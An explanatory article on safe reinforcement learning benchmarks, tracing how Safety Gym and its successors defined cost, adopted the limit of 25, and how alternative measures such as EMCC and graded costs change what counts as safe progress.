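# How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks shaped what counted as progress

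## What is a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, and where did the standard ones come from?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to do a task well while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, within a limit. A benchmark suite is a set of simulated tasks on which researchers train and compare methods. OpenAI released the best known suite, Safety Gym, in 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced its tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they also proposed how the whole field should define safety. Later suites adopted much of both the tasks and the definition.

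### Agents, returns and limits on cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when the task goes well. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. Training adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. An episode is one run of the task from a fresh start to a stopping point. In the Safety Gym experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Because starting positions and actions involve chance, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, so researchers judge a policy π by its expected return, $J_r(\pi)$, which they estimate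 by averaging over many episodes.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task: what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second signal. At every step the environment also reports a cost, which in Safety Gym is by default 1 if the agent did something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Summing and averaging the cost in the same way as the reward gives the expected cost, $J_c(\pi)$. The designer picks a cost limit d, and the problem becomes

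$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most a limit d. This formulation is older than deep learning, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. For small problems with known rules, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. The formulation also allows several costs, each with its own limit, though Ray and colleagues combined everything unsafe into one cost for their experiments.

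The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still run up several times the permitted cost in a single bad episode. A hard constraint is stricter because it allows no unsafe events at all. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, ruled out methods that respect a limit only in expectation because they had datacentre cooling in mind, where temperatures must stay below a threshold at all times. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average of the worst outcomes, and on each state separately, but their benchmark experiments used the plain average.

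Papers also differ in how they sum rewards and costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts later steps by multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Ray and colleagues defined their test problem with undiscounted sums, so a limit in Safety Gym is a number of unsafe steps per episode.

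### Two ways to train under a limit

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and lets the size of the penalty move. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where λ is the penalty weight. Training adjusts two things at once. The policy moves towards behaviour that scores well on reward minus λ times cost. The weight moves in proportion to the gap between measured cost and limit, and never drops below zero. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, λ goes up by 0.15; at a measured cost of 10 it comes down by the same amount. So the penalty grows for as long as the agent overspends and relaxes when it has room to spare. Any standard training algorithm can handle the policy half, which makes the method easy to add to existing code.

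Its weakness is delay, because λ responds to violations that have already happened. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, point out that the current value of λ may still lead to an unsafe policy, and that safety is assured only once training has converged. In an experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot kept its cost roughly within the limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty. Starting with a large λ does not solve the problem in general. In Achiam and colleagues' simplest environments, a starting value of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce return. Chow and colleagues searched over starting values for each problem.

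Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, computes a fresh penalty at every update instead of carrying one along. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and records rewards and costs. From these records the algorithm estimates how return and cost would change under slightly different policies. It then solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{s.t.}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr]\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

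The advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward or cost an action a brings in state s than the current policy brings there on average. The last condition keeps the new policy within a distance δ of the old one, where the estimates are still trustworthy. CPO has to use estimates because episodes from the old policy cannot give the exact return or cost of a new one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent method that builds on CPO, relies on the same kind of estimate. In practice, CPO simplifies the problem further by using linear approximations for return and cost, then shortens the proposed step until the new policy meets the limit, as estimated from the recorded data. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy would meet it, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

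Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one such update can go wrong:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This is a real guarantee of a kind the Lagrangian method lacks. It is also loose. At γ = 0.99 the denominator is 0.0001, which multiplies the rest of the fraction by 10,000, so the bound excludes large violations only when steps are very small. And it covers the exact update, whereas the working algorithm solves an approximation. The inventors described the guarantee as near-satisfaction of the constraint and added a safety margin of their own: in most of their experiments the algorithm limited a padded cost, made up of the true cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

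### How papers compared methods before Safety Gym

In 2018, readers had little evidence for judging which method was best, because each research group used its own tasks and scoring.

One practice was to compare methods by plotting cost over the course of training and inspecting the curves. Achiam and colleagues did this on two tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe zone; in Gather, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs. They averaged five or ten training runs per environment, each with its own seed (the number that fixes a run's randomness). CPO's cost curve stayed close to the limit in every plot, while the curve of the Lagrangian-style baseline swung above and below it, and the case for CPO rests largely on those plots. Chow and colleagues made much the same argument for their own methods,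 remarking that the Lagrangian approach "tends to jiggle around" the limit. Neither group specified how many spikes a method may show, or how high they may go, before it loses to a smoother one. Ray and colleagues, reviewing the practice in 2019, placed *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) in the same tradition. Its experiments used a two-dimensional planning problem.

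Other researchers measured safety by counting violations. Dalal and colleagues built a safety layer, a final stage of the policy that predicts one step ahead whether an action would break a limit and, if so, substitutes the closest action that would not. They tested it in two environments they built, one where a ball had to stay inside a box and one where a spaceship had to avoid walls. Any violation ended the episode, and they counted the episodes that ended this way. The safety layer's count was zero over ten seeds on each of four tasks. Ray and colleagues list two more papers, both from 2017, as counting entries into undesired states. In one, by Saunders and colleagues, a human could override the agent's actions. In the other, *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) corrected unsafe actions in robot reaching tasks.

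Ray and colleagues also favored a count, because it gives a figure for safety during learning, while a curve has to be judged by eye. They added that the count should cover everything the agent went through in training, not just separate test episodes. Dalal and colleagues' plotted count does not quite meet this condition, since it comes from evaluation episodes run after each training episode. Ray and colleagues proposed their own measure, the cost rate, which is all cost incurred in training divided by the number of time steps.

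Even when two papers both plotted curves, their results were hard to compare. Most of the cost curves for CPO in 2017 show the padded cost, because that is what the algorithm limited. Chow and colleagues compared their methods with a variant of CPO that uses a different training algorithm and omits the step-shortening search. They gave sensible reasons, including computing time and a fair match with their other baselines, but their comparison does not directly test the 2017 algorithm. Dalal and colleagues did not run CPO at all. DeepMind had released an earlier suite in 2017, AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small grid puzzles about various safety problems. Ray and colleagues noted that only one of these puzzles was meant to measure progress on safe exploration, which means avoiding unsafe events while still learning.

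### The 2019 case for constraints

Shared tasks alone would have made results easier to compare. Ray and colleagues also asked the field to adopt one definition of the problem, with safety as a constraint, whatever algorithm was used to solve it.

The standard benchmarks began from engineering practice, where safety standards identify hazards and require a system to avoid them, whatever its task. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only a reward, so a designer must combine task success and safety into one number and decide in advance how much task success makes up for one collision. Giving safety its own signal removes the need for that decision. Separate signals may also transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use to a robot that builds another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies to both robots.

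The right size for the penalty is also hard to find. No formula converts a safety requirement into a penalty, so the designer has to guess and then train an agent to find out whether the guess was good. Two sets of experiments give solid evidence of this difficulty. When Achiam and colleagues trained their four-legged robot on Circle with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, it pursued reward and accumulated enormous cost. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost and never learned to earn any reward. Dalal and colleagues fixed the size of the penalty and varied the width of the strip along the walls where it applied, trying six widths on each of four tasks with ten seeds apiece. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed between tasks with no visible pattern. A cost limit, by contrast, is in the same units as the safety requirement, so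 anyone can check after training whether the policy meets it.

Ray and colleagues also objected that a fixed penalty does nothing to ensure safe behaviour during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. This is true, but it is also true of Lagrangian methods, which solve the constrained problem without guaranteeing safety during training. A safety constraint specifies what the finished policy must satisfy, so staying within the limit during training depends on the algorithm. They acknowledged that the CMDP framework by itself provides no way to achieve or evaluate this.

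Multi-objective reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, also keeps reward and cost separate, but it treats them as two objectives to trade off against each other. The 2019 paper justifies a limit on cost instead by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which a further drop in cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. The limit marks that point, and once the agent is under it, only reward matters. This fits some hazards well, such as wear on a part or mild overheating. The fit is less obvious for a robot that hits people, where the saturation point would have to be at or near zero. The paper makes the claim as a general remark and doesn't work through cases.

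Ray and colleagues responded to an objection from researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend. Many of those researchers distrust hand-written objectives because a designer will forget something. A cost function is one more thing to write by hand, so on this view constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues replied that the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function just as well, and they conjectured that separating what to do from what to avoid would make the learning easier. They ran no experiment on this, and they wrote every cost in Safety Gym by hand. Their reply shows that constraints are compatible with learning from human judgements, but not that constraints make it easier to specify what an AI system should do.

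### Safety Gym's robots, tasks and layouts

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. It includes a toolkit for building environments and a ready-made set of benchmark environments. In each benchmark environment, a robot has to complete a task in a cluttered space.

The three robots are Point, Car and Doggo. Point moves on a flat plane and is the easiest to steer, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels that turn independently and a third that rolls freely, so driving and turning both require coordinating the first two. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

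Each robot faces three tasks:

- In Goal it drives or walks to a marked spot, whereupon a new spot appears elsewhere.
- In Button it has to touch whichever of several buttons is lit.
- In Push it moves a box to a marked spot.

All three pay a small reward for progress, such as moving closer to the goal, as well as a larger one for completion.

What counts as unsafe depends on the environment. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can physically enter but should not. Vases are light blocks that it should not touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that it must avoid. In Button, pressing the wrong button also incurs a cost. The robot senses these objects through simulated lidar, a ring of distance sensors with a separate reading for each type of object.

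There are three levels of difficulty. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is used to check that a method can learn the task at all. Level 1 adds some unsafe objects, and level 2 adds many more. Some details are a little arbitrary. For example, level 1 of Goal contains one vase that the robot can knock over without incurring a cost, and level 1 of Push contains a pillar that it can hit without incurring one. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of which involve costs.

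The suite randomises the positions of objects at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues thought that many earlier benchmarks let an agent succeed by memorising one good path, and that this was a particular problem for safety, where behaviour in unfamiliar situations is a central concern. Random layouts force the agent to learn something more general. The suite does not reserve certain layouts for testing, although the toolkit makes that possible.

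To check that reward and safety conflict, Ray and colleagues also trained agents on reward alone. These agents earned high returns but accumulated far more cost than the limit of 25 set for the constrained methods. Ray and colleagues chose that limit for their experiments, and the suite lets users choose their own. Among the constrained methods, Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than CPO, reversing the 2017 ranking.

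Running the whole suite took a lot of computation. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps per run and Doggo agents for 100 million, and every method had to be run with several seeds in every environment. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommended six environments for groups with less computing power. Four of the six use Point, the simplest robot, and five are at level 1, so a method could do well on these six and be almost untested with Doggo or among dense obstacles.

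### The suites that followed

Later benchmark builders changed the simulators, robots and speed more readily than the underlying problem. The Circle task, for example, appeared in the CPO experiments of 2017, remained in Safety Gym as an extra for debugging, returned as a full task in two later suites, and is still in the newest one, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). The main successors are listed below in order of appearance.

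- September 2021: Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, set out to compare reinforcement learning with classical control theory. Their tasks are balancing a pole on a cart and flying simplified quadrotors, and the suite also gives methods the equations of motion, which Safety Gym does not.
- January 2022: Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, collected 16 environments from earlier papers on a free physics engine, at a time when MuJoCo was still proprietary. He complained that many papers tested only a tailored set of tasks, and he judged safety solely at the end of training.
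- May 2023: Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, extended Safety Gym to seven tasks and eight types of constraint, with eight algorithms in a common code base. They advertise 11 agents, though their description of the test environments covers eight ready-made robots.
- October 2023: Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt Safety Gym after the software that connected it to MuJoCo had lost support. They added robots, speed-limit tasks and tasks for several agents, replaced Safety Gym's rudimentary camera input with more realistic scenes, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.
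- 2025: HASARD moved the problem into a first-person shooter game, where agents learn from the image on the screen. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as built on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom.
- 2025: SafeOR-Gym left robots behind for operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources.
- June 2026: CRAX runs both simulation and training on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites that simulate on ordinary processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and its navigation and speed-limit tasks descend from Safety-Gymnasium.

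## What does one unit of cost stand for?

In Safety Gym, one unit of cost means that the robot did at least one forbidden thing during one time step. Brushing a vase, driving into three hazards at once or hitting a moving object at full speed would each count as one unit in a single step. The benchmark results use totals of these units, so what they show about safety depends on how the suite computes cost.

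### From several signals to a single 0 or 1

At every time step Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element: one for hazards, one for gremlins, and so on. It also reports an aggregate, which users can configure as the sum of the separate costs or as an indicator. The indicator cost is 1 if any separate cost is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Writing $c_t^{(k)}$ for the cost of kind k at step t, it is

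$$c_t=\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_k c_t^{(k)}>0\Bigr].$$

Ray and colleagues used the indicator in all their benchmark environments.

Some of the separate costs start out as finer measurements. In Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the hazard cost is a weight times the gap between the hazard's radius and the robot's distance from its centre, so it grows as the robot goes deeper. For vases, the *free geom* page lists one cost for contact, one that scales with how far the vase has moved, and one that scales with its speed. The indicator removes this detail by turning every positive cost into 1, according to the source code of ALF, a reinforcement learning library that can load Safety Gym. For example, if a hazard has a radius of 0.2 and a weight of 1, a robot 0.19 from the centre has a raw cost of 0.01 and a robot at the centre has a raw cost of 0.2, but the indicator turns both into 1.

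The indicator also counts simultaneous violations as a single unit of cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, level 2 of the Goal task has ten hazards and ten vases that count toward the cost. A robot already inside a hazard can knock over a vase in the same time step without adding to the cost. Conversely, a single knock can add several units, because the cost for a vase's speed applies for as long as the vase keeps sliding fast enough. In the Button task, a wrong press adds cost only after a countdown of ten time steps.

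Unlike everything else in the environment, hazards don't slow the robot or push it off course, so their cost measures the time it spends inside them. A robot that crosses a hazard of width w at speed v, with time steps of length Δt, incurs about w/(vΔt) units of cost, so doubling its speed halves the cost. This measure suits hazards such as radiation or heat, where harm builds up with exposure, but not areas where people walk, because a fast robot is more dangerous there than a slow one.

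### Three episodes that each score 25

Ray and colleagues argued that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. They needed this premise to justify the cost rate, but they offered no test of it. Three invented episodes, each 1,000 steps long, show how strong the premise is.

In one episode, the robot drives into a hazard once and stays inside for 25 consecutive steps. In another, it clips the edges of hazards 25 times, for one step each. In a third, it touches a gremlin for 25 steps. All three episodes have a total cost of 25, exactly the limit that Ray and colleagues used.

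For a delivery robot in a hospital, the first episode could be a single trip through a freshly mopped corridor. The robot probably failed to detect the wet floor or judged the detour too long, and the harm depends on how the wet surface affects it along the way. In the second, the robot seems to know where the hazards are but passes too close to them. An engineer could fix that by adding a few centimetres to every hazard's radius. In the third, the robot has spent 25 steps pushing against something that moves, which in a hospital is likely to be a person or a bed. Few safety officers would approve the third robot just because its total cost matched the second's.

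The total cost can be higher for a mild contact than for a violent one. A robot that hits a gremlin at full speed and bounces off within one time step scores 1, while a robot that leans gently against it for 25 steps scores 25. In a real collision, the force of the impact would matter most, but the indicator doesn't measure it.

Equal cost totals correspond to equal risk when every unsafe step does about the same harm and the harms add up. Levels with only hazards come close to meeting these conditions, assuming the centre of a hazard is no worse than its edge. The conditions are least plausible in the Button environments and at level 2 of the other tasks, where one unit of cost can stand for either being in a hazard or physical contact.

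### Speed limits

Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks have no obstacles at all. Six standard simulated bodies, among them the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost for going too fast. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page gives the formula as

$$c_t=\mathbf{1}\bigl[v_t>v_{\text{limit}}\bigr],$$

where $v_t$ is the body's speed across the ground. For Swimmer, which wriggles from side to side as it advances, only speed along one axis counts.

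In the main text of the paper that introduced the suite, Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the speed itself, which would make it graded, but their appendix gives the 0-or-1 formula. Their results fit the appendix. PPO, a standard algorithm that they trained on reward alone, accumulated a cost of 944 per episode with Ant and 960 with Humanoid, and no body exceeded 1,000, the number of steps in an episode. Ant's top speed was above 5, so a cost equal to speed would have run into the thousands.

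Safety-Gymnasium's designers set each speed limit in the *Safe Velocity* tasks at half the top speed that PPO reached after training. That gives 2.62 for Ant, 3.21 for HalfCheetah and 0.74 for Hopper. The limits therefore depend on how well one algorithm learned, not on a hazard such as the speed at which a fall would break a leg. The documentation is also inconsistent about how long PPO trained, with a million steps in one version of the page and ten million in another. When the developers revised the limits for the second version of the tasks, Humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41 and Swimmer's rose almost fivefold.

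A unit of cost in these tasks is therefore one time step spent above half of PPO's top speed, by any margin. An Ant moving at 2.63 incurs the same cost per step as one moving at 5.2, which has nearly four times the kinetic energy. Time steps also vary in length between bodies. In CRAX, which inherited these tasks, Tomilin and colleagues list 0.05 seconds for Ant and 0.008 seconds for Hopper. If each speeding step adds 1 unit of cost, 25 units amount to 1.25 seconds of speeding for Ant and 0.2 seconds for Hopper.

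Ji and colleagues used indicators elsewhere too. In Circle, the cost is 1 whenever the robot is outside the safe zone, no matter how far outside it is. In one of their tasks with robotic hands, the cost is 1 if any of three joints in the forefinger leaves its permitted range, so it is the same for one joint a degree out of range as for all three as far out as they can go.

### Measuring how long a violation lasts

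Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, kept the indicator but computed a different measure from it. They argued that one long violation is worse than several short ones with the same total cost, because a long stay in an unsafe region does more harm. It also teaches the agent less, since an agent learns where the boundary is by visiting it.

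Their measure is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. During training, an algorithm collects a batch of episodes D, updates its policy and collects another batch. For each episode τ in the batch, one finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divides it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. The batch's score is the worst value in it, and EMCC is the average over batches:

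$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{MCC}_D\bigr].$$

Eckel and colleagues computed it separately for each third of training, and could restrict the average to the worst batches.

They tested five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task of their own. In Circle2D, the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular unsafe region in episodes of 50 steps. On its hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits the average of the worst outcomes, had the same cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to unbroken runs of 10 and 25 unsafe steps.

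Some of the comparisons are less secure than this one, because the batch score is a maximum over episodes and the batches differed in size. On Circle2D, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one. The worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single episode, which worked against CPO, so its advantage is probably real. On Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, the Lagrangian method TRPO-Lag had about half the cost rate of another, SAC-Lag (0.17 against 0.33), but a much higher EMCC in the last third (0.58 against 0.21). Batch size could explain part of that higher EMCC, because TRPO-Lag's score was the worst of 20 episodes and SAC-Lag's came from one.

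EMCC can also be low for an agent that is plainly unsafe. On the hardest level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the five methods over the last two thirds of training, at 0.19. It had learned to take the shortest route through the unsafe region, and its final policy had a cost of 9 against a limit of 5. CPO's final policy also exceeded the limit, at 8.28, while WCSAC's cost was almost zero. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which would expose a case like TRPO-Lag's. EMCC adds information to the total cost, but replacing the total with it would reward agents for speeding through hazards.

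Whether one long violation is worse than many short ones depends on the hazard. A motor that overheats for 25 seconds may burn out, while 25 separate seconds of mild overheating may do nothing. With collisions, many brief contacts may be worse than one long one, since each contact is a new impact.

### Grading each step

The other approach is to let the cost of a single step vary. Tomilin and colleagues did this for some of the tasks in CRAX. In Goal and Push, the cost of a round hazard i that the robot can enter is

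$$c_{\text{prox}}\,\max\bigl(0,\;1-d_i/r_i\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the robot's distance from the hazard's centre, $r_i$ is the hazard's radius and $c_{\text{prox}}$ is a weight. The cost is zero at the edge and rises to the full weight at the centre. Solid obstacles add a fixed charge for contact. CRAX sums all of these charges, so hitting two things at once costs more than hitting one. In Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazards, the cost is the square of the depth. A foot 10% of the way in costs 1% as much as a foot at the centre. In Height, the cost grows with how far the robot rises above a low ceiling.

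Much of CRAX still uses indicator costs, including those for leaving the arena in Circle and for putting the wrong foot down in Lift. The cost for breaking a speed limit can be set proportional to the excess speed, but by default it is 0 or 1. At the first difficulty level, the speed limits are rounded versions of Safety-Gymnasium's.

The table shows these measures for the three episodes from the delivery robot example. It assumes that the long crossing goes straight through the centre at a steady speed, that each graze reaches 5% of the way in, and that both CRAX weights are 1. For the third episode, it uses CRAX's cost for touching a solid obstacle.

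| Episode | Indicator total | Longest run ÷ episode length | Graded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps through one hazard | 25 | 0.025 | 12.5 |
| 25 grazes of one step each | 25 | 0.001 | 1.25 |
| 25 steps of contact | 25 | 0.025 | 25 |

The length of the longest run separates the grazes from the other two episodes, but not the wet floor from the patient. The graded total separates all three, but the gap between driving through a hazard and pushing against an object comes from the weights, which someone has to choose. With a contact weight of 10, the third episode would score 250, and with a weight of 0.1 it would score 2.5 and look almost as harmless as the grazes.

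The clearest illustration in CRAX's results of what grading captures is a pair of trajectories from Point Goal. An agent trained on reward alone reached 33 goals in an episode and went straight through the hazards. An agent trained with CRPO, a constrained method, reached 31 goals while steering around most of the hazards. An indicator would also make these two agents easy to tell apart. Tomilin and colleagues did not train agents on the same task under both kinds of cost, so their experiments do not show how much grading changes behaviour or the ranking of methods.

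### A limit on every state

All the measures so far add something up or average it, which allows a policy to make up for unsafe behaviour in one place with safe behaviour elsewhere. A constraint on every state rules this out. Ray and colleagues, who attribute the idea to Dalal and colleagues, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[c(s,a)\bigr]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

If c is an indicator, the left-hand side is the probability that the policy does something unsafe in state s. Setting d = 0.1 limits that probability to 10% in every state the policy visits. The constraint becomes hard when d = 0, because no chance of unsafe behavior is allowed, and all three of the episodes above would fail.

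This definition also makes the unit of cost clearer when the hazard has a natural scale. In Dalal and colleagues' datacentre example, c can be the temperature and d the highest temperature the equipment tolerates. Nobody has to decide how many minutes of slight overheating are as bad as one minute of severe overheating, because neither is acceptable.

Some states have no safe action. A robot moving fast towards a gremlin may be unable to stop or turn in time. The mistake happened several steps earlier, when the robot was still within the limit on immediate cost. Once a policy reaches such a state, it breaks the constraint, and the definition doesn't rank a policy that breaks it rarely and slightly above one that breaks it often and badly. A benchmark of imperfect methods needs such a ranking, and the obvious way to get one is to count violations, which is again a sum.

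CRAX's formal definition also requires a condition to hold for every state, but that condition limits the expected total of discounted cost from that state onwards, so a policy can still offset a higher cost at one step with a lower cost at another. Tomilin and colleagues tested only limits on cumulative cost, and they name this as a limitation.

### The case for the plain indicator

An indicator cost counts each step as 0 or 1, so the average total is the expected number of unsafe steps, and a limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps allows 2.5% of them to be unsafe. A graded total can't be converted into a number of unsafe steps. In CRAX's Pathway task at the first level, the agent trained on reward alone had a cost of 15, below the limit of 25. We can't tell from that total alone whether the agent rarely stepped in a hazard or did so often, with most of those steps adding little cost because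 the depth is squared.

Indicators are also easier to write down. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses constraints because rewards are hard to specify. Ubisoft's summary of the paper presents the restriction to indicators as a deliberate choice that makes specification easier, because the designer only has to define an event and say whether it happened. This matters even more outside simulation. *TraCeS* (2025), a paper on learning from sparse safety feedback, notes that constraints require a cost for every combination of state and action, and that methods usually assume these costs are known or supplied by the simulator. A simulator can report precisely how deep a foot is inside a hazard, whereas a person watching a real robot can usually say that something went wrong but would find it much harder to put a consistent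 number on how badly.

Ray and colleagues expected a cost for striking a human to carry over between tasks. If the cost records only whether contact occurred, it also carries over between robots. A cost based on force would need new thresholds for a heavier robot.

The hardest objection to answer is that graded costs make scores difficult to compare between suites. The designer has to decide how much a contact counts relative to a shallow step into a hazard, which is the kind of weighting that constraints were meant to avoid. If two suites choose different weights, the same behaviour gets different scores.

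But the indicator also assigns weights to harms. It sets them all to 1, so a step on a wet floor adds as much cost as a step spent pushing a patient. These weights are the same for everyone, but they poorly describe almost any real workplace. The CMDP framework allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, which would remove the need to weight one kind against another. However, Ubisoft warns in its summary that training with the ordinary Lagrangian method can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints at once. Researchers could still train on the single indicator and publish the separate costs next to it, since Safety Gym already computes them at every time step.

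## Why is the cost limit 25, and what does a limit above zero reward?

The usual cost limit of 25 began as a training setting in the 2019 Safety Gym paper. Ray and colleagues left the choice of limit to the system's human designer, but they needed a number for their own experiments. They set d = 25 for every constrained method without giving a reason, listing it alongside settings such as neural network size and steps per batch. In their 1,000-step episodes, this limit allows an average of one unsafe step in 40.

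A limit of 25 fits poorly with the paper's motivation, which begins with robots that should never injure people while they explore. It also gets little support from the paper's argument that safety requirements have a saturation point. For 25 to be that point, a robot with 10 unsafe steps per episode would have to be no safer in practice than one with 25, and Ray and colleagues did not argue this. They note in closing that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. If so, a much stricter limit may have been impractical, and zero was probably out of reach for the methods they tested, though they did not give this as their reason for choosing 25.

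### From one experiment to a default

Later researchers kept the limit of 25. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites it as typical for Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues made it the default for every task in CRAX, and call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below the limit.

CRAX shows that a fixed cost limit can be stricter in one task than in another. Its episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows ten times as much cost per step in the shortest task as in the longest ones. The tasks also differ in how much cost an unconstrained agent incurs. The table compares the limit with the final cost of PPO, trained on reward alone, at the first difficulty level.

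| CRAX task, level 1 | Steps per episode | Cost allowed per step | Cost of reward-only PPO | Cut needed to reach 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 1,153.0 | 98% |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 227.7 | 89% |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 0.025 | 100.4 | 75% |
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 0.125 | 84.8 | 71% |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 0.05 | 59.5 | 58% |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 0.025 | 45.0 | 44% |
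| Humanoid Height | 1,000 | 0.025 | 20.2 | none |
| Walker Pathway | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 15.0 | none |

Some researchers chose other values. The limit of 5 that Eckel and colleagues used in Circle2D allows one unsafe step in ten. Liu and colleagues tested methods at several limits in their suite for offline safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn from recorded data. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) set a separate limit for each of their six video-game tasks. The method that kept to those limits most consistently finished with costs close to 50 in three tasks and close to 5 in the other three. Tomilin and colleagues found the limits by experiment, looking for values that made each task hard but left some margin for error. This is a sensible way to set a game's difficulty, but it doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable.

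### Limits that do not bind

A limit is binding if an agent trained on reward alone would exceed it. If the policy with the highest reward already stays under the limit, it also solves the constrained problem. The right penalty weight is then zero, and a method can meet the limit without doing anything about safety.

This happens in the last two rows of the table, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where reward-only PPO finished with a cost below 25. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't bind there at level 1 and that methods differ only in reward. PPO also stayed under the limit on Walker Pathway at level 2, with a cost of 21.8.

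Their summary table still counts these results. A method wins a combination of task and level if it earns the highest reward among the methods with a cost under 25. PPO, which ignores cost, wins two of the 24 combinations (Humanoid Height at level 1 and Walker Pathway at level 2). PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian method built on PPO, also wins two.

Whether a limit binds depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. When Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC, another standard algorithm, on reward alone, its cost exceeded 25 on Humanoid Height. An agent that learns a task better, or differently, can exceed a limit that other agents stay under. A suite's designers therefore can't establish permanently whether a limit binds by testing a single baseline. The same limit may restrain the agents of 2019 but not those of a later year, or the reverse.

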